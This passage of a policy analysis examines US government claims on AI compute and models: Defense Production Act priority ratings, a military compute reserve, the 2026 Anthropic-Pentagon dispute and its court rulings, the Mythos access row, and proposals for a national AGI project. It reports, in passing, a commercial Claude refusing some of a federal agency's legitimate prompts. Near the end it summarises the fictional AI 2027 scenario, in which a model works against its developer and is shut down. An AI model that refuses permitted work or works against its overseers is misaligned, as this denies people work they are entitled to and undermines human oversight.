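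| Data centres on Army bases | None for military use | Developers chosen for two sites |

The Defense Department appears to have had little AI compute for classified work before the current expansion. When Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, arranged to use another 24 Nvidia H100s, its chief data officer said he knew of no one else in the department with as much compute for classified networks, ExecutiveGov reported. His remark probably predates the expansion and covers only the clusters he knew about. Leading AI companies were buying such chips by the tens of thousands.

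Even the planned machines are modest by commercial standards. At about 1,000 watts each, AWS's 100,000 federal GPUs would draw 100 megawatts. Newer chips and cooling might double that, to about a tenth of the 1.9 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The GPUs would make a cluster suitable for a leading AI project if they were all in one place, but the companies haven't said they will be.

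The military's wartime use of language models was smaller still. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Stanley reported 894 million tokens a day from AI agents working on military data. SCSP puts the peak at 20 billion tokens a day, perhaps because it counts more kinds of use. If one accelerator handles 1,000 tokens a second, it would take about 10 accelerators running all day to process the lower number of tokens and about 230 to process the higher.

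This estimate leaves out training, image analysis and sudden bursts of demand, so the real requirement was larger. Demand may also grow quickly. Stanley wants to extend the military's AI tools from about 50,000 users of its targeting system to more than three million people across the department. If token use rose in proportion, the peak based on SCSP's figures would require roughly 14,000 accelerators, still well below the number AWS plans to install.

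### Who would lose machines in an emergency

Cloud companies sell access to the same accelerator on different terms. The cheapest jobs are preemptible, meaning the company can stop them at short notice. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can usually keep a machine once they have it, but they have no guarantee of getting another. Customers with guaranteed capacity pay for a fixed amount over months or years. A provider that had to give machines to the government would normally start with the weakest contracts, cutting off preemptible jobs first, then on-demand customers, then those with guaranteed capacity.

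Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accelerators and has promised the Defense Department a share of them in an emergency. The table shows who would lose machines if the department called for 30,000 or 50,000.

| Current use | Accelerators | Lost if the call is for 30,000 | Lost if the call is for 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Preemptible jobs | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
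| On-demand customers | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Guaranteed customers | 60,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The smaller call stops every preemptible job and takes half the on-demand machines, but doesn't affect customers with guaranteed capacity. The larger call takes all the preemptible and on-demand capacity and a sixth of the guaranteed capacity. The provider's own AI work complicates this order. Google, for example, trains its own models on the same fleet it rents out. If the agreement let a provider protect its own work, outside customers would lose more.

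The trigger would need careful wording, because an agreement that required only a declared national emergency could be used at almost any time while the 2025 energy emergency remains in force. A narrower clause might require a named conflict and a written request from the defence secretary. It would also have to set the number of machines, the notice period, the price and the date when the provider gets the machines back.

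SCSP's model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a Cold War scheme in which airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies and in return become eligible for its peacetime business. The military calls up the aircraft in stages, so a small crisis takes only some of them. A compute reserve could copy this, with a first stage limited to preemptible machines. Customers with guaranteed capacity would then know that they would keep it in all but the largest crises, and the provider could charge less for capacity at risk of being taken.

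A voluntary agreement doesn't protect a cloud company from damages as a rated order does, so the company might have to pay damages if it broke a guaranteed contract to honour the agreement. To avoid this, the company could write an exception into its customers' contracts, or the department could add a priority rating to its order when the emergency came. But the rating itself would give the department much of the priority it needed, so the agreement would mainly settle practical details in advance.

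### Why the department might not be able to use the machines

Security approval is probably the largest obstacle. A computer system needs one authorisation to handle government data and another to connect to a military network. Stanley listed both among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" that his office is trying to clear for AI. Classified work also requires guards, sealed rooms and cleared staff, which an ordinary data centre lacks. CoreWeave brought in the defence contractor Leidos to handle accreditation and secure design.

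With a right to 30,000 commercial machines, the department might therefore still be able to use only a few of them for classified work in the first weeks of a war. It could free some of its secure machines by moving unclassified work, such as routine logistics, to the commercial ones. But the number of secure machines would still limit how much targeting and intelligence work it could do.

Agencies can copy secret files to a commercial site only if they have approved the site beforehand. Otherwise, they must bring the machines to the data. They may also have to wipe or destroy drives that have held secrets before returning the machines, so a customer displaced for a month could wait more than a month to get its capacity back.

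The layout of the cluster matters most for training, because the accelerators that train a large model exchange results constantly and need very fast links. Machines taken from preemptible and on-demand customers would probably be scattered across several sites. They could still answer users' requests well enough, because each request needs only a few chips. To train a large model, the department would need one intact cluster, and an AI developer with a guaranteed contract is the customer most likely to be using one.

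Providers could then be unable to follow the cut-off order. A provider that protects guaranteed customers can easily supply the department with serving capacity, but it might have to evict one of its largest tenants to supply a training cluster.

A displaced developer could resume from its last saved copy of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that copy might take up about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could move in under 20 minutes. Finding another cluster would take much longer when little compute is available, and engineers would then have to copy the training data and adapt their software to the new machines. If the replacement used a different kind of chip, such as Google's TPUs instead of Nvidia's GPUs, the delay could last weeks or months.

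### Priority or ordinary purchasing

The military mainly argues that its need for compute can rise much faster than it can buy more. Stanley told Congress that users quadrupled during the war with Iran, when AI-supported systems helped American forces strike about 13,000 targets. Daily AI data consumption rose eightfold. Waiting a month for more compute matters a great deal when a war lasts only weeks. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that Stanley's office calls compute a "bottleneck" and that retired general David Deptula warned that a shortfall "could be catastrophic".

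Enemies can also destroy capacity. Iran attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, and drones hit three AWS facilities. A military that had bought enough compute for its plans could lose some of it on the first day. The risk of attack is a better argument for priority than growing demand is, because officials can forecast growth and budget for it, but they may need to replace destroyed capacity at once.

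Critics can answer that the department already buys compute. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at the September 2026 price of $3.28 an hour would cost about $287 million. That is 3% of the value of the Microsoft agreement and about 0.02% of the $1.45 trillion the department has requested for 2027. Secure hosting would add to the cost, but even several times $287 million would be a small part of the budget. Stanley's own plan relies on industry capacity that is "already available today", which makes it hard to argue that the military can't buy compute without priority.

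Buying compute in advance also avoids the hidden costs that critics see in priority ratings. An agency that pays to keep 10,000 machines idle for an emergency has to justify the expense every year. If it could interrupt other customers for free, it would have little reason to ask how many machines it needs.

The case for buying compute weakens if the shortage worsens. CNAS (2026) argues that the department will depend at least as much on commercial infrastructure as on commercial models, while competition for chips, energy and network capacity grows. Even if no large cluster were for sale at short notice, the department could buy an option on one, paying an annual fee and then the full price if it used the machines.

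That option would work best for capacity that officials had already approved for classified data. AWS's planned federal sites would qualify, but commercial customers couldn't use them in peacetime. A provider could instead build a site that meets the security rules and rent it to companies until an emergency, if officials were willing to allow classified work on hardware that commercial customers had used. Such a site would cost more to build and run, and the department would probably have to pay the difference.

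## Claims on AI models and the capacity to run them

A government that takes 30,000 accelerators still needs a model to run on them. It could download a free one or train its own, but training a leading model takes months and specialised staff. A security agency in a hurry will usually want a model a company has already finished.

Because models are easy to copy, a company can install one on an agency's own machines without depriving its other customers. But the company has limited serving capacity, the compute it uses to answer users' requests, so putting an agency's requests first makes other users wait.

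In 2026 American officials clashed with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over both its models and the capacity to run them. In February the Defense Department tried to change the terms on which it used Claude. In April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to share a newer model, Mythos, with more companies.

### The February 2026 ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans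 and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

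Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a company too dangerous for military systems would not also be too important to do without. By then Anthropic was the only company among its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

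Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat. A designation was easier to carry out because it needed no cooperation from Anthropic, but it deprived the department of a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised on 24 February. Talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

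### The designation in court

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different supply chain laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

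In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it due process. The government had justified the designation with a four-page memo from Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Lin also counted the DPA threat against the government, reasoning that officials wouldn't try to compel supplies from a company they really suspected of sabotage. She left the department free to choose another vendor.

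The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges had stressed at the hearing in May that Claude is unpredictable. Unpredictability is a poor reason to single out one supplier, since the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. The stronger reason is that the department no longer trusted Anthropic, although Lin found that the distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism.

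Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the request was still pending in late November.

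The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld therefore still keeps Anthropic out of military work. Neither court decided whether the DPA could have forced the company to supply Claude on the department's terms, and that question remains open. According to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), Trump cited the DPA in September as one of the powers he already has to deal with threats from AI.

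### Can the DPA override a supplier's terms?

The fullest legal analysis, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), argues that the government's authority under the Act depends on what it demands. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote it the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though his article gives the government's arguments considerable credit.

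The simplest demand is for faster service. Running a model for a customer is plainly a service, so Title I covers it, and Rozenshtein considers it well established that a rated order could move the government to the front of Anthropic's queue for the same product other customers get. That would have helped the department very little in February, because it wasn't complaining about slow service.

The department wanted Claude without the two limits, and on that point the rules on rated orders initially favour Anthropic. A supplier can reject such an order on only a few grounds, one of which is that the buyer won't or can't accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Both limits had been in every version of the department's usage policy, so they look regularly established. The government could answer that Anthropic had dropped other limits for the military, which suggests that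 its terms were always negotiable.

The government could also argue that Claude is the same product with or without the limits. It could cite Lin's findings that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody. This is the weaker of Anthropic's two arguments, because a hire car without a mileage limit is still the same car, even if the hire company never offers it that way.

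Anthropic's better argument, about its regular terms, also has a gap. Anthropic can reject an order on those grounds only if the Commerce Department doesn't direct otherwise. Commerce could tell Anthropic to accept, and Anthropic would then have to argue that the DPA itself doesn't let Commerce do this.

Alternatively, the government could use its allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government in the dispute. But presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War, and courts are wary of agencies that claim vast authority from ambiguous text. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The government would have a stronger case here than it had on tariffs, because the DPA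 is explicitly a law for directing the economy.

Commerce's regulation is another obstacle, because it reserves allocation for cases that priority ratings can't handle. Hegseth had told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. That statement would make it hard for officials to show that only an allocation order for Claude could meet the need.

The government could therefore almost certainly get priority use of Claude on Anthropic's usual terms. It has an arguable case for removing the two limits, but it would probably need Commerce to intervene and a court to read the DPA generously. Charlie Bullock, who has also studied how the law applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

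### Retraining a model or taking its weights

Removing a contract clause doesn't change how a model responds. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude. It refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. If Claude's training made it refuse surveillance or targeting work, the department might need a retrained model as well as a new contract.

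Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, describe Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. The undisputed account of the 24 February meeting is that he made a narrower threat, to compel the company's services "without the restrictions". Officials could still demand a redesign in future.

A supplier would have a better chance of resisting a demand for a retrained Claude. A company can normally refuse to supply something it doesn't sell, and a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product than a Claude with fewer contract terms does. The Commerce Department can override this exception too. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe the Defense Production Act lets them make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest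 appeals court, disagrees. He argues, in work that Rozenshtein cites, that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant such a power.

The government's best reply is that the DPA defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. Retraining a model is a kind of development, but it is less clear whether the definition obliges a company to develop something against its will, since Congress may have meant to cover only development work that companies already sell.

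In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. The Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so Apple's success gives an AI company only limited support. Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that training a model is a form of expression, and that the government can't force it to express values it rejects. Courts haven't settled this question.

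Winning in court might not get the government a good model, since Anthropic's engineers could resign rather than retrain Claude. Officials could instead demand Claude's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, and have another contractor retrain the model. But Anthropic sells the use of Claude, not weights for customers to modify, so it could again argue that the government was ordering something the company doesn't supply.

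A company that received any of these orders would probably obey under protest, because wilful disobedience is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. The threat of such an order may be useful to the government even if the government would lose in court, but it didn't change Anthropic's position. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, though they may never have objected to them.

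### The dispute over access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model can find and exploit software flaws, so the company withheld it from the public and gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. By late April about 50 organisations had access, including the National Security Agency (NSA), and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

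The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the expansion. An administration official confirmed this to Lowenkron and Anderson that night (*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The opposition itself is therefore fairly well established, though the official was anonymous.

The White House's reasons for opposing the expansion are less certain. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites both security and compute. The *Journal* reported that David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a company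 spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" and described talks with the government about bringing in more organisations as collaborative.

If the 70 newcomers used Mythos as heavily as the first 50, total demand would rise to 2.4 times its previous level. Anthropic could then serve all 120 without delays only if the first 50 were using less than about 42% of the capacity set aside for Mythos, or if it moved accelerators from its other models. Moving accelerators might leave less compute for ordinary Claude customers. Both sides had reasons to misstate whether there was enough capacity. Anthropic wouldn't want customers to think it was short of compute, and officials may have found capacity a convenient objection to a plan they disliked anyway.

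The two motives call for different remedies. Every organisation with access to Mythos is another place a hacker might steal it from, and extra accelerators would not reduce that risk. A shortage of capacity would end once the new compute arrived, or once Anthropic promised to serve agencies first. The government could also have paid for reserved capacity.

There is better evidence that security was a serious concern, because Anthropic had itself restricted Mythos for fear of misuse. The only evidence for the capacity motive is one newspaper's account, repeated by other outlets, of what officials believed about a private company's hardware.

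The capacity motive is still plausible, because the government's own use of Mythos was growing, and officials who expected to rely on it had good reason to limit the number of other users. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court indicate that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. On the same day as the *Journal*'s report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain designation.

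If capacity was part of the reason for its opposition, the White House was in effect making a priority claim without a rated order. Reports describe the opposition but mention no legal order. Anthropic still had a lot to lose by ignoring the White House, because it had only recently begun to repair its relations with the administration. The 70 companies would also have had little basis for a lawsuit if they had no contracts yet. A company that Anthropic never admitted to the programme might not know it had been a candidate, whereas a patient who went without Tepezza knew that the drug existed and that supplies had stopped.

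Some of those companies could have used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. Denying them access would have reduced the risk that the model leaked but left those flaws open for longer, and officials who objected on security grounds had to weigh these two risks. Those who objected on capacity grounds were choosing whether to use limited computing capacity for the government's defences or for everyone else's.

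### Conditions on use and certainty of supply

A developer usually knows better than its customers how its model fails. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on ethical grounds, but also because it made a technical judgement that Claude would make deadly mistakes. If the government can compel supply on any terms, a commander is free to ignore that judgement. The military does its own tests before it deploys a model, which provides some protection. But an official under pressure to field a system has less reason to look for its weaknesses than a developer that can still refuse to supply it.

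The designation could also deter this kind of refusal. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has a stake in the case, but it gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, a loss few companies would risk over two contract clauses.

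The government's worry is also reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that the military can't plan properly around a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Michael told the court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be unworkable for an officer facing an incoming missile. There is also a democratic objection, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and another company's conditions might be much worse than Anthropic's.

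A sudden cut-off is less of a danger than Michael's memo implied, because Anthropic can't switch off a copy that the department already has. The department depends on Anthropic more for the next model than for the current one. A deployed Claude model doesn't improve, and each replacement requires a new round of training. A supplier that refused to provide one would leave the military with an ageing system while its adversaries moved to newer ones.

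How serious either concern is depends on whether the department can buy a comparable model elsewhere. If several companies sell models that are about as good, it has little need to compel any of them, but Anthropic's limits won't prevent the uses it objects to, since a competitor can supply a model for them. If one company has a model that nobody else can match, its safety conditions matter most, but officials would also be most tempted to use the DPA, because a refusal would leave the government without an equivalent.

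Contracts could ease some of this tension. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, and an agreement could add a fixed notice period and a right to keep using models already deployed. The department would then have assured access for every use the contract allowed, but it still couldn't use the model for autonomous weapons if the supplier refused to allow it.

Rozenshtein would rather have Congress set the rules for military AI. A law on autonomous weapons and surveillance would define what the department could do with any supplier's model, and he thinks Anthropic would be far more comfortable selling to a military bound by such a law. But Congress might act slowly or choose limits much looser than Anthropic's.

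The government could also lose some of its existing powers if it uses the DPA against a reluctant AI company. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that doing so would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Most of the DPA is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, which gives Congress a chance to say whether a rated order can override a supplier's limits on how the government uses its product.

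## How priority claims could shift who has the most capable AI

A developer that loses accelerators to a priority claim keeps its staff and its existing models, but it will probably finish its next model later. Whether the claim changes who has the most capable AI depends on how much compute the government takes, which companies lose it, and whether a rival receives it.

### Turning lost compute into lost months

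When compute grows steadily, a loss of compute can stand for a loss of time. Suppose developers' compute doubles every T months and the government takes a share s. They keep 1 − s of what they had, which is as much as they had some months earlier. The setback in months is:

T × log2(1/(1 − s))

The table sets T at nine months, the doubling time that Epoch AI estimates for the computing power sold each quarter.

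| Share the government takes | Setback if it takes installed compute | Setback if it takes only new deliveries, for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 3.7 months |

The last column is lower because new deliveries make up only half of the installed total after one doubling. A 20% claim on deliveries therefore removes 10% of the total.

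Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time describes chip sales, not installed chips, though the two double at the same rate if growth stays steady for long enough. The formula also assumes that developers never replace what they lose. After a single seizure, normal deliveries would gradually shrink the setback. A 20% claim would set developers back 2.9 months at first, 1.4 months after nine months, and 0.7 months after eighteen. If the government kept taking a fifth of the growing total, the setback would stay at 2.9 months.

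The weakest assumption is that capability depends only on compute, because developers also improve their models with better algorithms. If algorithms contributed as much as extra compute and kept improving at the same rate, the setback in capability would be half as long. But researchers test new algorithms on accelerators, so a large claim would slow that work too.

A developer can also protect its research by serving fewer users. If it uses half its compute for serving, it could absorb a 20% loss of its total compute by cutting its serving capacity by 40%. Its users would then be affected first, and the lost revenue would leave it with less money for chips later.

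### A claim on one company

A claim spread evenly across all developers delays them all without changing their ranking, but a much smaller claim on one company can change that ranking.

Suppose the leading developer has 10% of the world's compute and its nearest rival has 8%, which puts the leader 2.9 months ahead. The government then claims 3% of the world's compute. If every developer loses the same share of its compute, each falls back about 12 days. If the whole claim falls on the leader, it drops to 7%, falls back 4.6 months and ends up 1.7 months behind the rival, whose compute hasn't changed. If the government also gives the claimed compute to the rival, the rival leads by almost six months.

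These shares are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google and Meta owned around a third. The 100,000 GPUs that AWS plans for federal work would be at most about 1% of the world total, or four days of growth in that total. If they all came from OpenAI at its end-2025 size, the loss would set it back roughly three to six weeks.

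Rated orders would probably affect AI developers unevenly, because the exception for a company's own goods protects developers that keep all their machines for themselves but not those that rent compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A long series of rated orders could therefore help developers that own their compute, even if no official intended it.

But developers can move in or out of the exposed group quickly. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns. A company that rents out a site like this can no longer say it keeps all its compute for itself.

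Losing one large cluster may matter more than losing the same number of chips scattered across smaller sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer that lost a record-sized site and had to train at a site half that size would be set back about seven months on that trend, even if it had plenty of smaller sites.

### The proposal for a DX-rated AGI programme

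The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains the most explicit American proposal to combine priority ratings with a race for advanced AI. The top recommendation of the commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

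The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give projects in the "AI ecosystem" a DX rating, according to eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*. Commission member Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies. The commission left the details to the executive branch.

Those details would determine who gained. If only one company had a DX contract, its orders would come before its competitors' at every American supplier. If all the large developers had one, the rating wouldn't put any of them ahead of the others, much as an A-1 rating stopped putting one war contractor ahead of another in 1941. Startups and universities without a rated contract would still have to wait.

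A DX rating for the whole industry would also do little to increase the supply of accelerators. AI chip designers already use nearly all the scarce packaging and memory, so there are few other buyers to displace, and the rating wouldn't bind TSMC in Taiwan. It could do much more to help AI companies get transformers and gas turbines, for which data centres compete with utilities. Most military programmes have only a DO rating, so they too would have to wait behind AI companies for any part that both needed.

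In a less drastic proposal from OpenAI, its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), urged Congress to build up a dedicated government supply of compute, comparing it to the petroleum reserve.

### How large a model could pooled compute train?

The largest gain for a single American project would come from combining compute that competing companies now use separately. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that a national project could complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

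This figure comes from two estimates. The first is based on the government spending 0.8% of GDP a year, as it did at the peak of the Apollo programme. Three years of that spending, about $244 billion a year, would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2×10²⁹ operations. The second is based on projected Nvidia sales in the United States and assumes that one project gets most of the chips. That would give it the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a run of about 3×10²⁹ operations.

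Such a project would no longer lack money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, roughly 2% of GDP. As a share of the economy, that is two and a half times Apollo's peak and five times the Manhattan Project's. A government would mainly add the power to make those companies use their machines to work on the same model.

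Berg and Ho estimate that pooling, with no extra chips, would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project. They think this would bring future training runs forward by about a year. This part of their estimate bears most directly on priority claims, because a government could in principle order the pooling.

The estimate of 27 million H100s now looks low. Epoch AI estimates that the world had roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents of working AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on how long chips take to install. If the United States has 72% of this and the total grows 2.5-fold a year, American data centres will have about 54 to 72 million by the end of 2027.

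Electricity may be a tighter limit than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each, and that newly planned gas plants could supply this, with priority orders under the DPA to speed up construction. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumes 550 watts each in 2027, which would raise the requirement to about 15 gigawatts. The government could avoid building a giant site by using data centres that already have power, but it would then have to train one model across many locations.

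The gain in time may also be smaller than Berg and Ho's headline figure of two years. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would reach 2×10²⁹ operations early in 2029 without a national project, so a national project that finished a run of that size by the end of 2027 would save a little over a year.

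Even that assumes engineers could use the machines at once. Developers normally run a series of smaller experiments before a large training run, and these take time however many chips are available. Berg and Ho note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. They also warn that a national project might begin during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia might be unable to deliver the chips.

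### The Defense Production Act in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of how a government might do this is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. It describes an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced model is working against it. OpenBrain shuts the model down and trains a weaker one whose reasoning people can read, and as a result loses its lead over DeepCent.

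The president then uses the DPA to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. If compute doubles every nine months, the increase would equal a year of growth.

The five companies agree to this in return for concessions, including a role in the merged project. Their consent matters because the president would have trouble forcing them. Closing five projects to enlarge a sixth would be hard to reconcile with Commerce's duty to spread the burden of an allocation order among suppliers. Commerce could rewrite the rules, but the companies would sue.

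Actual compute is also more spread out than in the scenario. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world total. Dean estimated in early 2025 that Google and Meta used about 30% of their AI compute to develop advanced AI and most of the rest to run services such as recommendations. If that is still roughly right, all the leading American projects together have perhaps 30% to 40% of the world's compute. To reach 50%, the government would have to take machines from ordinary businesses too.

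The scenario is useful mainly because it includes a safety reason for consolidation. OpenBrain had slowed down to make its AI safer, and the extra compute lets it do so without falling behind. After three months with about five times DeepCent's compute, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. So even in a story where AI systems do almost all the research, a large compute advantage produces only a moderate lead at first.

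The authors don't recommend what happens in this ending and say they aren't particularly attached to the scenario. The scenario shows that the steps can form a coherent story, but it gives little evidence that a president would take them.

### One project or several

The case for a single project starts from the belief that advanced AI will decide wars. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would ask whether they needed an "AGI Manhattan Project". By December 2026 the government had asked for its own clusters and for priority in emergencies, but it hadn't publicly tried to merge the companies' projects.

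The best safety argument for a single project is that a developer with a long lead can stop without falling behind. When several companies are close together, each has reason to fear that a pause will let another overtake it. A merged project with three or four times the current leader's compute might be able to spend several months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead. There would also be fewer teams that might build an AI nobody can control.

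*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, leans against centralisation. It agrees that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, though regulation could also reduce it to some extent. A merger would also remove the safety benefits of competition, which leads companies to look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

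Forethought is much less sure that a merger would lengthen the American lead over China. Pooling compute would speed the project up, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and China might merge its own projects in response. If the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, a pause would also be harder to defend politically, even with a comfortable lead.

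Security is another common argument for a single project. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the result of a training run without paying for it. A single project would have fewer networks to defend and easier access to government protection. Forethought replies that it would also be a more attractive target, and sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies or make them protect themselves.

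Some security weaknesses would remain after a merger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which are open to compromise. It recommends solving such problems whether or not the country launches a national project. A merged project that bought the same parts would have the same problem, so the finding supports better security but only weakly supports centralisation.

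Forethought mainly objects that one project would have too much power. Customers would lose the bargaining power that comes from having several suppliers. The project would also be closely tied to the government, and fewer people outside it would have the expertise to notice if something were wrong.

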